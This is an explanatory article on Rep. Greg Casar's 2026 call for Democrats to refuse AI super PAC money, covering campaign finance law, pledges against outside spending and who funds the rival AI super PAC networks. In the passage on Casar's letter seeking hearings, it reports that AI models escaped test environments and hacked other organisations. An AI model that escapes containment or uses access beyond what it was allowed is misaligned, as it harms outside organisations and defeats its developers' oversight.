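# Greg Casar's call for Democrats to reject AI super PAC money in the 2026 midterms

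## What did Greg Casar ask Democrats to do?

On 30 September 2026, Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, urged his party to refuse money from billionaires who made their fortunes in artificial intelligence. The midterm elections, which decide every seat in the House of Representatives and about a third of the Senate, were five weeks away. AI companies and their investors had become among the biggest spenders in the campaign, usually through super PACs, which are political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate spending with them.

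Casar singled out Leading the Future (LTF), the largest network of AI super PACs. It began in August 2025 and raised more than $50 million by the end of that year, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). Its backers include Greg Brockman, president of ChatGPT maker OpenAI, and Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data-analysis company Palantir. LTF supports candidates of both parties who favour light national regulation of AI instead of differing state laws. Casar likened it to the American Israel Public Affairs Committee (AIPAC), a pro-Israel lobby whose super PAC has spent millions of dollars against Democrats critical of the Israeli government.

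Casar is a former labour organiser who joined Congress in 2023. He leads the Congressional Progressive Caucus, the organised left wing of the Democrats in Congress, and is the youngest person ever to lead it, according to NOTUS in *The Top House Progressive Says Democrats Need a New Economic Message*. The caucus has more than 100 members, and he will chair it again in the Congress that opens in January 2027, according to Birenbaum (2026) in *Greg Casar lays out progressive agenda for Democratic majority*.

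The post gives him a platform but little power over caucus members. The caucus expects them to vote with its positions two-thirds of the time but requires no stance on AIPAC, as Kane (2026) found in *Despite Anti-AIPAC Rhetoric, Congressional Progressives Rally Behind AIPAC-Backed Incumbent*. In May its campaign arm endorsed Rep. Adriano Espaillat of New York, who had taken around $150,000 that election cycle from AIPAC and donors who gave through it. Casar held up AIPAC as the model of money Democrats should reject, but his own caucus did not enforce that norm.

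### Two statements, eight weeks apart

Casar made the case in an interview with the cable channel MS NOW on Thursday 6 August 2026. The progressive news site Common Dreams reported that he criticized LTF and "AI billionaires that are lobbying for no regulation". He said Democrats would soon find LTF and the big donors who oppose AI regulation "as toxic as AIPAC is today".

Casar also argued that refusing the money could help Democrats win. He said more than three-quarters of Americans want sensible rules to prevent mass unemployment, mass surveillance and risks to national security. If Democrats clearly sided with them, he argued, the party should win over voters, even if it did not win over all the money. He accepted that Democrats would give up some advertising but claimed, perhaps wrongly, that the votes they gained by being believable on AI would be worth more. He told The New Republic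 that week that AI PACs could spend huge amounts to try to silence people, but that Democrats should choose what voters want over what big money wants.

Casar was not the first to ask. In April, advocacy organisations had written to a group of Democrats urging them to reject LTF's support, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

Casar issued the shorter statement on 30 September, after The New York Times obtained an internal message from Brockman, who with his wife had given LTF $25 million. Brockman wrote that they had no plans to give more for now. "The pressure is working," Casar responded, as Johnson (2026) reported in *Reject AI Billionaire Cash, Progressive Caucus Leader Casar Tells Democrats*. He wrote that progressives had worked hard to make LTF "as toxic as AIPAC" and that one of its biggest donors was now backing out. He said Democrats needed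 to stand with the people and "reject AI billionaires' money".

Casar wrote the appeal on 30 September. It is often dated to October, probably because Common Dreams published Johnson's report on 1 October and the news site Truthout carried it later that day.

In August, Casar predicted that LTF would become toxic, and by the end of September he presented a donor's decision to stop giving as the result. Brockman's message gives this link some support, because he complained that LTF kept reflecting on OpenAI and had become a distraction for people there. However, he does not mention progressives in the lines that Johnson quotes.

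### The argument and the bills behind it

Casar urged Democrats to distance themselves from rich donors well before LTF existed. After the party's losses in 2024, he concluded that it had failed to separate itself from corporate interests and had let Republicans portray it as out of touch. In The Texas Tribune's *Progressive Rep. Greg Casar has a playbook he wants Democrats to use* (2025), he called for "authentic candidates" who run on small donations and said voters want officials who do not take large amounts of corporate PAC money. The same year, he told MSNBC (now MS NOW) that Democrats should "clearly sever our ties with the billionaire class".

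When the Washington news site NOTUS asked him to elaborate, his answer was milder than the slogan. He said Democrats should campaign on taxing billionaires, raising wages and getting big money out of politics, and should be willing to lose an invitation to "a fancy dinner or two" if that helped them win. He was asking them not to let donors set the message, but he did not tell them to return every rich supporter's cheque.

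Several colleagues objected even to that. Sen. Ruben Gallego of Arizona, who needed to raise $75 million to win a state that leans Republican, told NOTUS that he would take money from anyone willing to help him defeat Republicans. Rep. Jasmine Crockett of Texas pointed to JB Pritzker, the billionaire Democratic governor of Illinois, and argued that the party should judge donors by their values. Rep. Pramila Jayapal, who chaired the Progressive Caucus before Casar, largely agreed with him but said that some billionaires in her district want higher taxes on their wealth.

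Casar had a stronger case to put to such colleagues about AI money. The objection that a donor may share the party's values is weaker against a super PAC that exists to win the opposite of the policy Democrats are trying to pass. Common Dreams reported that when Casar first called for a tax on AI, in May 2026, he warned that AI companies were already spending hundreds of millions of dollars on elections to shape which regulations Congress would consider. He said lawmakers should act before the companies grew richer.

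Casar introduced that tax as a bill on 6 August, the day of the MS NOW interview, with Reps. Valerie Foushee of North Carolina and Sara Jacobs of California (U.S. Congress, *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, 2026). His office explained how the tax would work in *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026). A large AI company would pay tax on its revenue from AI products or the value of the tokens it sells, whichever is higher. (Tokens are the small pieces of text that a language model reads and produces, and companies commonly price their services by the token.) Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so there may be no sale to tax. In that case, the company that deploys the model would pay if it uses the model to cut its workforce costs.

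The revenue would go to a new Work Protection Administration inside the Department of Labor. The agency would give states, cities, tribes, nonprofits, unions and schools grants to hire people to build housing, modernise infrastructure and care for children and the elderly. The tax rate would rise with the unemployment rate, so that the fund grows when more people need jobs. Casar's office also argues that the existing tax code gives companies a tax break when they automate a job away, and that the new tax would correct this.

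Nobody knows how many jobs AI will destroy. Thomas Davenport, an information technology scholar at Babson College, told The New Republic that there are no good measures of AI-related job loss, and Morgan Frank of the University of Pittsburgh said that people in the industry have dominated the forecasts. The bill's supporters reply that the tax would adjust to whatever happens. Serena Booth, a Brown University computer scientist who backs the bill, argues that the tax will raise little if Silicon Valley is wrong about replacing millions of workers. That does not quite follow, because the tax falls on tokens and sales, and only its rising rate depends on joblessness. A company could sell a lot of AI that displaces no one and still owe a large amount.

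Casar insisted that this was "not a messaging bill". Gene Sperling, who directed the National Economic Council under Presidents Clinton and Obama, helped him draft it.

Four days later, on 10 August, Casar and 18 other members wrote to the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, about the companies' conduct. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each disclosed that their models had escaped test environments and hacked other organisations. The members asked for immediate open hearings at which the chief executives of the largest AI companies would answer questions under oath and independent experts would testify about the dangers. Casar's office published the request in *Casar Leads Call For Congressional Hearings With AI CEOs* (2026). In Semafor's *Progressive lawmakers prepare AI regulation push* (2026), Casar also outlined a wider programme that included stronger data privacy and limits on AI surveillance,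 and he hoped for allies among civil libertarians on the right.

Casar's most drastic proposal was the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. He and Sen. Bernie Sanders of Vermont announced it on 3 September and unveiled the bill itself on 23 September, a week before the appeal, as PBS News reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

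The official summary from Sen. Bernie Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. It also includes any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing the US government. A system would only have to equal people to fall under the permanent ban, which is a lower bar than the bill's name implies. The bill would also stop development of other advanced AI until a new cabinet-level agency had written safety rules and a process for reviewing models. A company that broke the ban would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution, and a person would face up to 20 years in prison. Casar argued for the bill in the announcement from Sanders's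 office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, by saying that cutting-edge AI is "less regulated than the average food truck".

These bills had little chance in a Republican-controlled House. Their prospects depended on Democrats winning the majority, and then on which Democrats won and who had helped elect them. A super PAC that wants light regulation would try to fill those seats with people who would vote against a token tax or a pause. Casar's appeal was therefore partly an effort to protect his own legislative programme, and a Democrat who thinks that programme unwise has less reason to follow it.

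### Which money did Casar mean?

LTF is the only certain target, since Casar named it both times. His two statements describe the other donors differently. In August he described them by their policy aims, as people lobbying for no regulation and donors against AI rules. In September he described them by the source of their wealth, as "AI billionaires", and did not mention policy.

The difference in wording matters most for Public First, a rival network that wants stronger AI safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. Anthropic gave $20 million to the network's nonprofit arm, Public First Action. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave $1 million to the network's super PAC in May, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026). Under the August wording, this money is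 acceptable, or at least not what Casar was complaining about, but under the September wording, Amodei's gift looks very much like an AI billionaire's money. Anthropic's larger gift is harder to classify because it came from a company rather than a person.

Foushee, one of Casar's closest partners, has benefited from the Public First network. The Nation (2026) reported that the network's Jobs and Democracy PAC spent more than $1.6 million in the final week of her primary to help her beat a progressive challenger. Five months later, she introduced the AI tax bill with Casar. He did not ask her to disown the help in either of his statements. The Nation argued that the distinction between good and bad AI money is a sham because both Anthropic's PACs and its rivals' PACs oppose candidates who promise to take on the AI lobby.

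Casar has also challenged Anthropic directly. On the day he asked for hearings, he led a letter to Amodei demanding details of three incidents in which Anthropic's models had hacked other companies. On 2 September he told both OpenAI and Anthropic that their answers fell short, as his office announced in *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026). He may still find some of Anthropic's policies useful, but his proposals go a good deal further than Public First's published priorities, which include keeping the states' power to regulate AI, protecting whistleblowers and making developers of advanced AI report to the authorities.

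Casar most likely meant donors who oppose regulation. His August wording was more careful than his September line, and it came with an argument. The September line was a quick reply to news about LTF, so "AI billionaires" most naturally refers to the people behind LTF. But he never said that money from the pro-regulation side is welcome, and a Democrat who wanted to refuse AI money from both sides could quote him in support.

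It is also unclear whether Casar's request covers money from other companies. Meta has backed its own PAC, which spent more than $1.2 million on state-level primaries in Texas. The PAC is not part of LTF, and Meta is a corporation rather than a billionaire, but Casar's remark to The New Republic about "these AI PACs" is vague enough to include it.

Read literally, the September sentence also forbids ordinary donations from AI billionaires, the only money from them that goes into a candidate's own account. Individuals may give directly to a campaign up to a legal limit, which Rep. Ro Khanna of California put at $3,500 when he spoke to NOTUS in 2025. Khanna refuses PAC money but thought gifts of that size from billionaires were "perfectly fine". Casar's record suggests that he did not mean to rule them out. He has objected to unlimited spending, and the agenda he promoted for 2026 included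 a ban on super PACs.

A candidate who wanted to comply could not always tell what to refuse. LTF has a nonprofit arm, Build American AI. Common Dreams quoted AI Money Watch, a project of the advocacy group Demand Progress, describing it as a dark money group, meaning it can pay for political messages without naming its donors. Public First Action does not have to disclose its donors either. Build American AI had endorsed 43 House members by August, and a Democrat who took Casar seriously would presumably have to consider declining an endorsement too, even though it is not money.

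Casar did not say whether "reject" meant that Democrats supported by LTF should disown its advertisements, ask LTF to take them down, or promise in advance to do without its help. They have no donations from LTF to return, because a super PAC is not allowed to give candidates anything. It buys advertisements itself, whether or not the candidate wants them.

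## Can a candidate refuse money from a super PAC?

A candidate has no legal right to stop a super PAC's advertising, so refusing its help takes more than returning a cheque. Democrats' options depend on a few rules that keep candidates separate from the groups that spend on their behalf.

### Why the largest gifts go around the candidate

The Federal Election Commission (FEC) enforces campaign finance law. Its *Contribution limits for 2025–2026* (2025) shows that the $3,500 limit on a person's direct gifts, which Khanna mentioned, applies to each election. The primary and the general election count separately, according to the legal blog Inside Political Law (2025), so a donor can give one candidate $7,000 over the whole campaign.

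Brockman and his wife gave LTF $25 million. They can give a candidate at most $7,000 each, or $14,000 together. Giving that much to one candidate in each of the 435 House races would cost them about $6.1 million, less than a quarter of what they gave LTF. If a candidate returned their $14,000, LTF would have just as much to spend.

Two court rulings in 2010 created this gap. In *Citizens United v. FEC*, the Supreme Court allowed corporations and unions to spend unlimited amounts on independent expenditures, which openly support or oppose a candidate but are made without that candidate's cooperation. The Court reasoned that the government may limit political money to prevent corruption, and that spending does not corrupt if the candidate has no part in it.

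*Citizens United* dealt with spending, but the law still capped contributions to the groups that did the spending. SpeechNow.org, a nonprofit that wanted to pool individuals' money for election advertising, challenged a $5,000 cap. A district court first refused to block the cap because it thought nominally independent groups could become "conduits for corruption", according to the FEC summary of the case. The federal appeals court in Washington disagreed in March 2010, two months after *Citizens United*. It reasoned that if independent spending cannot corrupt, neither can contributions to a group that only spends independently. The case concerned contributions from individuals, but super PACs may now also take unlimited sums from companies and unions.

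If the judges are right that independent spending does not put politicians in anyone's debt, Casar is asking candidates to refuse very little. Campaign Legal Center, which campaigns for tighter rules on political money, disagrees. In *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026), it argues that a super PAC can decide who wins a close race and whether the winner then supports a bill the super PAC's donors oppose. The centre wants to overturn the legal framework that allows unlimited spending. Until that happens, Congress cannot cap donations to super PACs, and any refusal has to come from candidates.

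The courts' argument works only if the spending is independent, so the law bans campaigns and super PACs from coordinating. If a campaign helped plan a super PAC's advertisement, the cost would count as an illegal contribution to the candidate. Candidates get around this by posting their wishes in public. They often use "red box" messages to tell super PACs what to say for them, as The American Prospect (2026) explained in an article on super PACs in Democratic primaries. A campaign typically puts the red box on its website, where anyone can read it, to avoid private contact with the group.

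Candidates often cite the coordination ban when a super PAC helps them. The ban prohibits them from planning advertising with the group, but they can still publicly ask it to stay out of the race. A candidate who denounces super PACs while keeping a "red box" online, with messaging guidance for outside groups, is making little effort to refuse their help.

Nonprofits can also make it hard for a candidate to know whose money to reject. The appeals court left the disclosure rules in place, so super PACs must report their donors, but nonprofits that spend on elections, known as dark money groups, usually do not have to. If one of these groups gives to a super PAC, the super PAC reports the group's name but not the names of its donors. A candidate who rejects support from AI billionaires may not find out before election day that one of them paid for an advertisement.

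### What a candidate can still do

The simplest step is to return direct gifts from AI executives and investors. This is the only option that sends money back, but the amounts are small. Many Democrats already refuse money from corporate PACs, which are ordinary company-sponsored committees that can usually give a candidate $5,000 per election. End Citizens United's *No Corporate PAC Democrats* counts 99 Democrats in Congress who have promised to refuse this money, the most since the group began tracking them in 2018. But LTF is not a corporate PAC, so a candidate can keep the promise and still benefit from millions of dollars of LTF advertising.

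A candidate can also decline an endorsement, such as the ones LTF's nonprofit arm gave to House members. The group then has one fewer name to show other politicians, but it can still run its advertisements.

A candidate can go further and denounce the advertisements. On 23 November 2026, the Democratic National Committee (DNC) announced that candidates in its 2028 presidential primaries must disavow any super PAC or dark money group that advertises for them or against their Democratic opponents. Those who do not will lose their place in the party's debates. The rule does not cover House and Senate primaries, though Sanders called for similar rules there.

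The candidate faces a serious penalty, but the super PAC faces none. Greenwood (2026) pointed out in *What the DNC's 'Fair Campaign Practices' Pledge Means for Super PACs* that the group can keep spending after the candidate denounces it. The pledge also covers only advertising, while some super PACs now organise events and knock on doors. A Democratic operative who has worked for such groups told Greenwood that candidates would probably have to give up red boxes but super PACs would certainly stay in the primaries. Rob Flaherty, deputy manager of Kamala Harris's 2024 presidential campaign, worried that the rule would favour candidates rich enough to fund their own campaigns. He also foresaw a nominee denouncing a super PAC in the spring, then needing its help against the Republican in the autumn.

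Asking a group to stop may work better, at least in theory. Denise Powell, a Democrat running for a House seat in Nebraska, said repeatedly that she would not accept money from any PAC involved with the issue of Israel. Democratic Majority for Israel (DMFI) then cancelled the advertising it had planned for her, apart from $659 worth that a small cable station ran by accident.

The remaining spending moved to another committee, New Democrat Majority PAC, for a total of $39,341, according to an advertising advisory that The American Prospect reported on in April 2026. DMFI's PAC replied that it had not transferred money to any outside organisation during the campaign. That could be literally true, because one group can cancel an order and another can place a similar one without any payment between them. But in documents at local television stations, the change was described as "moving money",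 and The American Prospect found in May that the second PAC had increased its order by about the amount that DMFI cancelled. The sums were tiny by AI super PAC standards, but the method would work just as well with millions. Powell's refusal did not protect her politically either, and her opponent's campaign called her "Dark Money Denise".

### The People's Pledge

Each of these steps binds at most one candidate. A pact between opponents can do more, because each has a reason to watch the other. The best-known example comes from the 2012 Massachusetts Senate race between Scott Brown, the Republican incumbent, and Elizabeth Warren, his Democratic challenger. Outside groups had already started spending millions of dollars on attack ads there, according to WGBH (2012), a Boston public broadcaster. In January, the two candidates signed an agreement called the People's Pledge.

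Under the pledge, if an outside group ran an advertisement that supported a candidate or attacked the opponent, the candidate who benefited had to pay a fine of half the advertisement's cost to a charity the opponent chose, as Brady-Myerov (2012) reported for public radio. If a group spent $1 million attacking Brown, for example, Warren would owe $500,000 from her campaign account to a charity of Brown's choice. The pledge covered television, radio and the internet, so groups could still send leaflets by post. Blue Mass Group (2012), a Massachusetts political blog, published the joint letters in which Brown and Warren told outside groups and broadcasters about the deal.

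An oil industry lobby soon ran radio advertisements that helped Brown, so he honoured the pledge by giving $35,545 to an autism charity that Warren had picked, according to ABC News' *Scott Brown Donates $35K to Autism Charity to Satisfy Anti-Super PAC Pledge* (2012). The two candidates then extended the pledge to issue advertisements, which discuss a politician's record or policies without openly asking for a vote.

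The fine alone should not have been enough to keep outside groups away. A group that spent $1 million would cost its preferred candidate $500,000, so the candidate would still come out ahead if the group's advertising was about as useful as the candidate's own. Embarrassment probably mattered more. A candidate who had to write a large cheque to a recipient chosen by an opponent would be in the news for it, and a group that wanted to help would not want to cause that.

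Outside groups accounted for 9% of all spending in Massachusetts, compared with an average of 57% in competitive Senate races in Virginia, Wisconsin and Ohio that year, according to Common Cause's *A Plea for A Pledge*. Common Cause, which campaigns for limits on political money, also found about $3.3 million of dark money in Massachusetts and between $13.6 million and $19.8 million in each of the other three states. In Massachusetts, 36% of television advertisements were negative, compared with 84% elsewhere.

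These figures probably overstate the pledge's effect a little. Common Cause, which wanted other candidates to adopt the pledge, compared one race with three others. Outside groups still spent about $8 million in Massachusetts. If that was 9% of the total, the race cost almost $90 million, so the share was low partly because Brown and Warren raised so much themselves. Still, the pledge is probably why outside groups largely stayed off the air in one of the most closely watched races in the country. Public Citizen's *Pledge to Deter Outside Spending in Elections Made Strides in 2014* (2014) judged the agreement almost entirely successful.

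The People's Pledge proved hard to repeat because both candidates have to agree to it. When Brown ran for the Senate again, in New Hampshire in 2014, he turned down the pledge he had championed two years earlier, according to Public Citizen's *Secret, Outside Money Will Dominate NH Senate Contest*. By then, candidates were demanding the pledge about as often to attack an opponent as to keep money out, according to WBUR's *Candidates Ramping Up Calls For People's Pledge* (2014).

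Others object to such pacts in principle. The Institute for Free Speech's *The People's Pledge Gimmick* (2015) presented them as politicians' response to a new source of criticism. Citizens have a right to pool their money and speak about candidates, and voters may not benefit when two candidates agree to silence everyone else. The objection is strongest when an incumbent is hiding something the challenger cannot afford to publicise.

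Larry Cohen, a former union president and longtime DNC official, has led an effort to revive the pledge for Democratic primaries. The 2026 version raised the fine to 75% of an ad's cost when a dark money super PAC pays for it and kept the fine at 50% for an ordinary PAC. In March, Brad Lander, who was challenging Rep. Dan Goldman in New York, asked Goldman to sign. Goldman offered to denounce super PAC spending and stop negative messages, with no fine. The Politics Brief, a New York newsletter, reported that Goldman's counter-proposal also called for seven televised debates and that the two never reached a deal. By June, super PACs had spent money supporting Goldman and promised to spend for Lander. Lander's campaign said the pledge was meant to bind him only if Goldman also signed.

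### How promises leaked in 2026

Candidates who pledge to refuse corporate PAC money can still receive it indirectly through leadership PACs, which are separate from super PACs. Members of Congress set up leadership PACs to support their party's candidates, and many of these committees take large sums from corporate PACs. In *How Corporate PAC Money Gets to Democrats Who Swore It Off*, Kalra (2026) reported for NOTUS that candidates who took the pledge, particularly in the closest races, were relying on donations from leadership PACs.

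Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, and Pete Aguilar, who chairs the House Democratic Caucus, have leadership PACs that support candidates in swing districts. *Jeffries and Aguilar Top House Democrats in Corporate PAC Cash* (Shaw, 2026) reports that they also raised more from corporate PACs than any other House Democrats. Candidates who accept their help after pledging to refuse corporate PAC money have probably kept their word in the narrow sense, since the pledge covers only what corporate PACs give them directly. A Democrat who promised to refuse AI money would need to decide whether the promise covers AI money that has passed through the party.

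Claire Valdez's campaign is an example of a super PAC helping a candidate who is supposed to have refused such help. Valdez, a state assembly member and democratic socialist, ran in the June primary for an open House seat covering parts of Brooklyn and Queens. American Priorities, a super PAC that allies of progressives created to counter pro-Israel spending, backed her and Darializa Avila Chevalier, another left-wing candidate in the city. By mid-June the two had benefited from an estimated $2 million or more, according to Jewish Insider's *Progressive anti-Israel super PAC backs candidates*.

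On 8 June two of Valdez's opponents, Antonio Reynoso and Julie Won, said in a joint statement that all the candidates had committed at the start of the race to reject super PAC spending and that Valdez had broken the promise. They also accused her campaign of updating its red box straight after the first televised debate so that super PACs would attack her rivals, according to BKReader's *Valdez Faces Scrutiny Over PAC Money in NY-7 Race*.

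The super PAC's donors made this more awkward. Some had also given to Republicans. Nazar Khan, co-founder of TeraWulf, a bitcoin mining company that is moving into AI data centres, had given American Priorities $250,000. Valdez and Avila Chevalier both wanted a national halt to building AI data centres. Khan's gift supported candidates who opposed his company's business, so it would be odd to treat it as an attempt to buy their votes on AI, but a simple rule against money from the AI industry would still apply to it.

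Valdez responded that she had not known about the super PAC's spending, and pointed to her 22,000 individual donors. Her campaign manager said she was the only candidate in the race who did not take money from the real estate industry. Goldiner reports in *Reynoso accuses Valdez of being 'beholden' to 'boss' Mamdani* that Valdez made a similar charge against Reynoso at a radio forum. Valdez also noted that AI companies, the crypto industry and AIPAC were spending millions of dollars on the midterms. "The way that some people are countering that is by also spending money," she said.

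The first answer is reasonable but incomplete. The law forbids Valdez to plan the spending with American Priorities, so she could well have learned of it when everyone else did. But once she knew, she could have asked the group to stop. Her published answers instead defended the spending, which is hard to reconcile with a promise to reject it. The red box accusation is more serious, because a candidate who tells super PACs what to say can hardly claim to have no part in their message. Her campaign's reply, as BKReader printed it, did not address that accusation.

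Reynoso was not in a strong position to complain, however, because several super PACs supported him too. If a friendly super PAC's spending breaks a candidate's promise, he had also broken his. Sterne (2026), in *Mysterious pro-Reynoso super PAC is funded by teachers union, not AIPAC*, reported a week before the primary that the biggest spender among them, Real Fight NYC, had received money from the American Federation of Teachers, a union. Valdez had wrongly guessed that AIPAC was behind the group.

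Avila Chevalier, who wants to ban super PAC money from elections, faced the same criticism and made the same distinction. She did not discourage American Priorities from spending in her race, but she said she controlled her campaign and the money it received, which a Democrat supported by LTF could also say.

Valdez won with about 58% of the vote to Reynoso's 33% in the election-night count, according to PoliticsNY's *Claire Valdez wins Democratic primary in NY-7* (2026). New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, had also endorsed her, and 78% of the district approved of him in one poll, so it is hard to tell from the result whether voters minded the super PAC.

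## Who pays for the AI super PACs, and what do they want?

Two networks with opposite aims, Leading the Future and Public First, account for most of the AI money in the 2026 midterms. Each has a super PAC for Democratic races, another for Republican races and a nonprofit arm. Altogether, AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

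### Who funds Leading the Future

Almost all of Leading the Future's known money came from three households. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded the Silicon Valley venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each. Greg Brockman and his wife Anna together gave $25 million. All three households have an interest in OpenAI, because Andreessen Horowitz has invested in it and Greg Brockman is its president.

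Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, part of the researcher Molly White's election spending tracker, lists the gifts by date. Andreessen and Horowitz each gave $12.5 million on 22 August 2025, a week after the super PAC registered, and the same amount again on 11 February 2026. The Brockmans made their gifts on 12 September 2025. Perplexity, an AI search company, gave $100,000.

Joe Lonsdale's company and Ron Conway together gave about 1% of what the super PACs raised, though news reports often name both men among LTF's main backers. Lonsdale's company gave $250,000 to the network's Republican arm, and Conway, a venture capitalist, gave $500,000 to its Democratic arm.

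The $50 million that some sources credit to the firm Andreessen Horowitz is the same money as the $25 million that others credit to each of its founders, given in four gifts. Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) reports only $12.5 million per founder because it appeared 12 days before they gave again. In a complaint to the FEC in May, Campaign Legal Center (2026) counted the money twice, listing $25 million from each founder and another $50 million from their firm. Without the firm's entry, the gifts on that list add up to $75.1 million, exactly the total that Citation Needed's tracker shows for LTF's lead super PAC. The firm's entry raises the sum to just over $125 million, which matches Campaign Legal Center's figure for what a few tech investors had spent on the network.

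LTF has also used the $125 million figure for a different total, telling NOTUS that its whole network, including its nonprofits, raised that much in the second half of 2025. The lead super PAC's filing for that period showed $50.3 million. Outsiders cannot check the difference, because nonprofits do not have to name their donors. Some of the difference may have been pledges, since Andreessen and Horowitz did not make their second gifts until February. The $100 million that Fortune (2025) reported at the launch must have been mostly pledges, because donors had paid in only $25 million by then.

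### How the network spends it

LTF's lead super PAC mostly gives its money to other groups. By the end of June 2026 it had given $20 million each to Think Big, which works in Democratic races, and American Mission, which works in Republican ones. Those two groups buy the advertising. In October a new arm, Building the Future, began running advertisements for candidates who support data centres, the large computing sites that AI companies need.

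The network also spends money in state politics. Axios reported that in the first quarter of 2026 it sent $3 million to a Florida committee that supported Byron Donalds, a Republican running for governor. Totals for congressional races don't include this money.

By late November the network had spent $37.3 million on 50 congressional races. About half of it supported Republicans and $10.3 million supported Democrats. The network spent the remaining $8.2 million attacking one Democrat, Alex Bores, a New York state assembly member who co-wrote the state's AI safety law. LTF supported candidates from both parties but spent nothing against any Republican, so Democrats had more reason to fear it.

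The network's leaders also come from both parties. Zac Moffatt co-founded Targeted Victory, a Republican consultancy, and Josh Vlasto used to work for the New York Democrats Andrew Cuomo and Chuck Schumer, according to Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight*. Nathan Leamer, another Targeted Victory veteran, runs the nonprofit arm, Build American AI.

LTF gave Build American AI $5 million in 2025. The nonprofit paid social media influencers to promote the American AI industry and present Chinese AI as a threat, according to Wired reporting cited in Campaign Legal Center's complaint. A nonprofit like this can also run issue ads about candidates. If the ads avoid phrases such as "vote for" or "defeat", it only has to tell the tax authorities once a year how much it raised in total.

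### The case for one national rulebook

LTF's leaders say they want national rules for AI. Vlasto told Axios' *Scoop* that the candidates LTF supports would pass "a strong and smart national regulatory framework for AI". He said the framework would create jobs, win the race against China and protect children, users and communities. Moffatt and Vlasto told NOTUS that leadership in AI would define economic growth and national security, and that lawmakers "can't afford to be distracted by demagoguery".

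They would do this through pre-emption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Congress can set a minimum standard that states may exceed, or it can make the federal rule the only one, as LTF wants. A single federal rule would probably override at least part of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, which Bores worked on. The act requires AI companies to report safety incidents and publish information about their safeguards.

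Supporters of pre-emption argue that differing state laws confuse companies operating in several states and slow innovation. That is a reasonable complaint, since a developer usually sells the same model in every state and may end up building it to suit the strictest law. Defenders of state laws reply that a gridlocked Congress might never produce a good national standard, while states can act quickly and meet their own needs. The Texas Tribune reported that members of Congress had introduced hundreds of AI bills by the spring of 2026 and that all had stalled. Congress twice rejected limits on state AI laws in 2025, with opposition from both parties.

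Pre-empting state AI laws would amount to deregulation if the national standard were weak, but the public would lose little if it were strict. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" that would override state laws it considers an undue burden. The goals Vlasto listed include no specific duty for AI companies, and NOTUS called the phrase "national regulatory framework" an industry euphemism for blocking state laws.

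Casar therefore goes further than the stated position of LTF's donors when he describes them as "lobbying for no regulation." LTF has endorsed three House Democrats, Val Hoyle, Rob Menendez and Ritchie Torres, who have all said that AI needs regulation. But his description would be close to the truth if Congress overrode the state laws and put little in their place.

### Public First and "Anthropic's super PACs"

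Former House members Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, founded Public First Action, the nonprofit at the centre of the rival network. The nonprofit has ties to three super PACs. Public First PAC raises money for both parties' races, Jobs and Democracy PAC supports Democrats, and Defending Our Values PAC supports Republicans.

Public First Action defends the states' power to regulate AI. When Anthropic announced its first gift to the group, it said the group opposes federal efforts to freeze state progress "without adequate federal safeguards", according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*. That condition leaves room for a deal in which states give up some power in return for a strong federal law.

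Not all of the network's candidates share its priorities either. Defending Our Values spent about $234,000 to help Alex Mealer, a Texas Republican who wants uniform national AI rules. She told The Texas Tribune that she looked forward to helping enact the White House framework, which urges Congress to override state AI laws.

Critics often call these committees Anthropic's super PACs. The company has given $40 million to Public First Action, but it says that none of it can go towards elections. The gifts came in this order:

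- On 12 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced a gift of $20 million. Many people assumed it would pay for campaigning, and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) presented it that way.
- In April, a spokesperson said that Anthropic had barred the use of this money to influence federal elections, according to Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*.
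- In May, Dario Amodei made his personal gift of $1 million to Public First PAC. It had no such condition, and the super PAC could spend it on campaigns, the Washington Examiner reported.
- On 21 July, Anthropic (2026) announced another $20 million. It said that both of its gifts were for public education and policy work, and that neither could be used to influence a federal, state or local election.

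Both company gifts therefore carried the same condition, except that in April the spokesperson mentioned federal elections, while the July statement also covers state and local ones.

Donors other than Anthropic could easily have paid for the network's campaigning. Public First Action said it had raised more than $80 million by 30 June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic gave $20 million of that. The nonprofit gave nearly $10 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC between April and June, according to super PAC filings cited in Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). The filings name the nonprofit as the source, so voters cannot tell which of its donors supplied the money.

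The condition matters less than it seems, because money is interchangeable. If Anthropic pays for a nonprofit's policy work, the nonprofit can spend more of its other donors' money on elections. Anthropic's executives and employees also provided much of the $3.4 million that Public First PAC raised between April and June. It is fair to say that Anthropic strengthened the network behind the advertisements, though it did not buy them.

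Calling LTF "OpenAI's super PAC" is a similar mistake. The Brockmans gave their own money, and OpenAI is not among the donors that gave LTF's super PACs nearly all their money.

### Meta, the Guardrails Alliance and others

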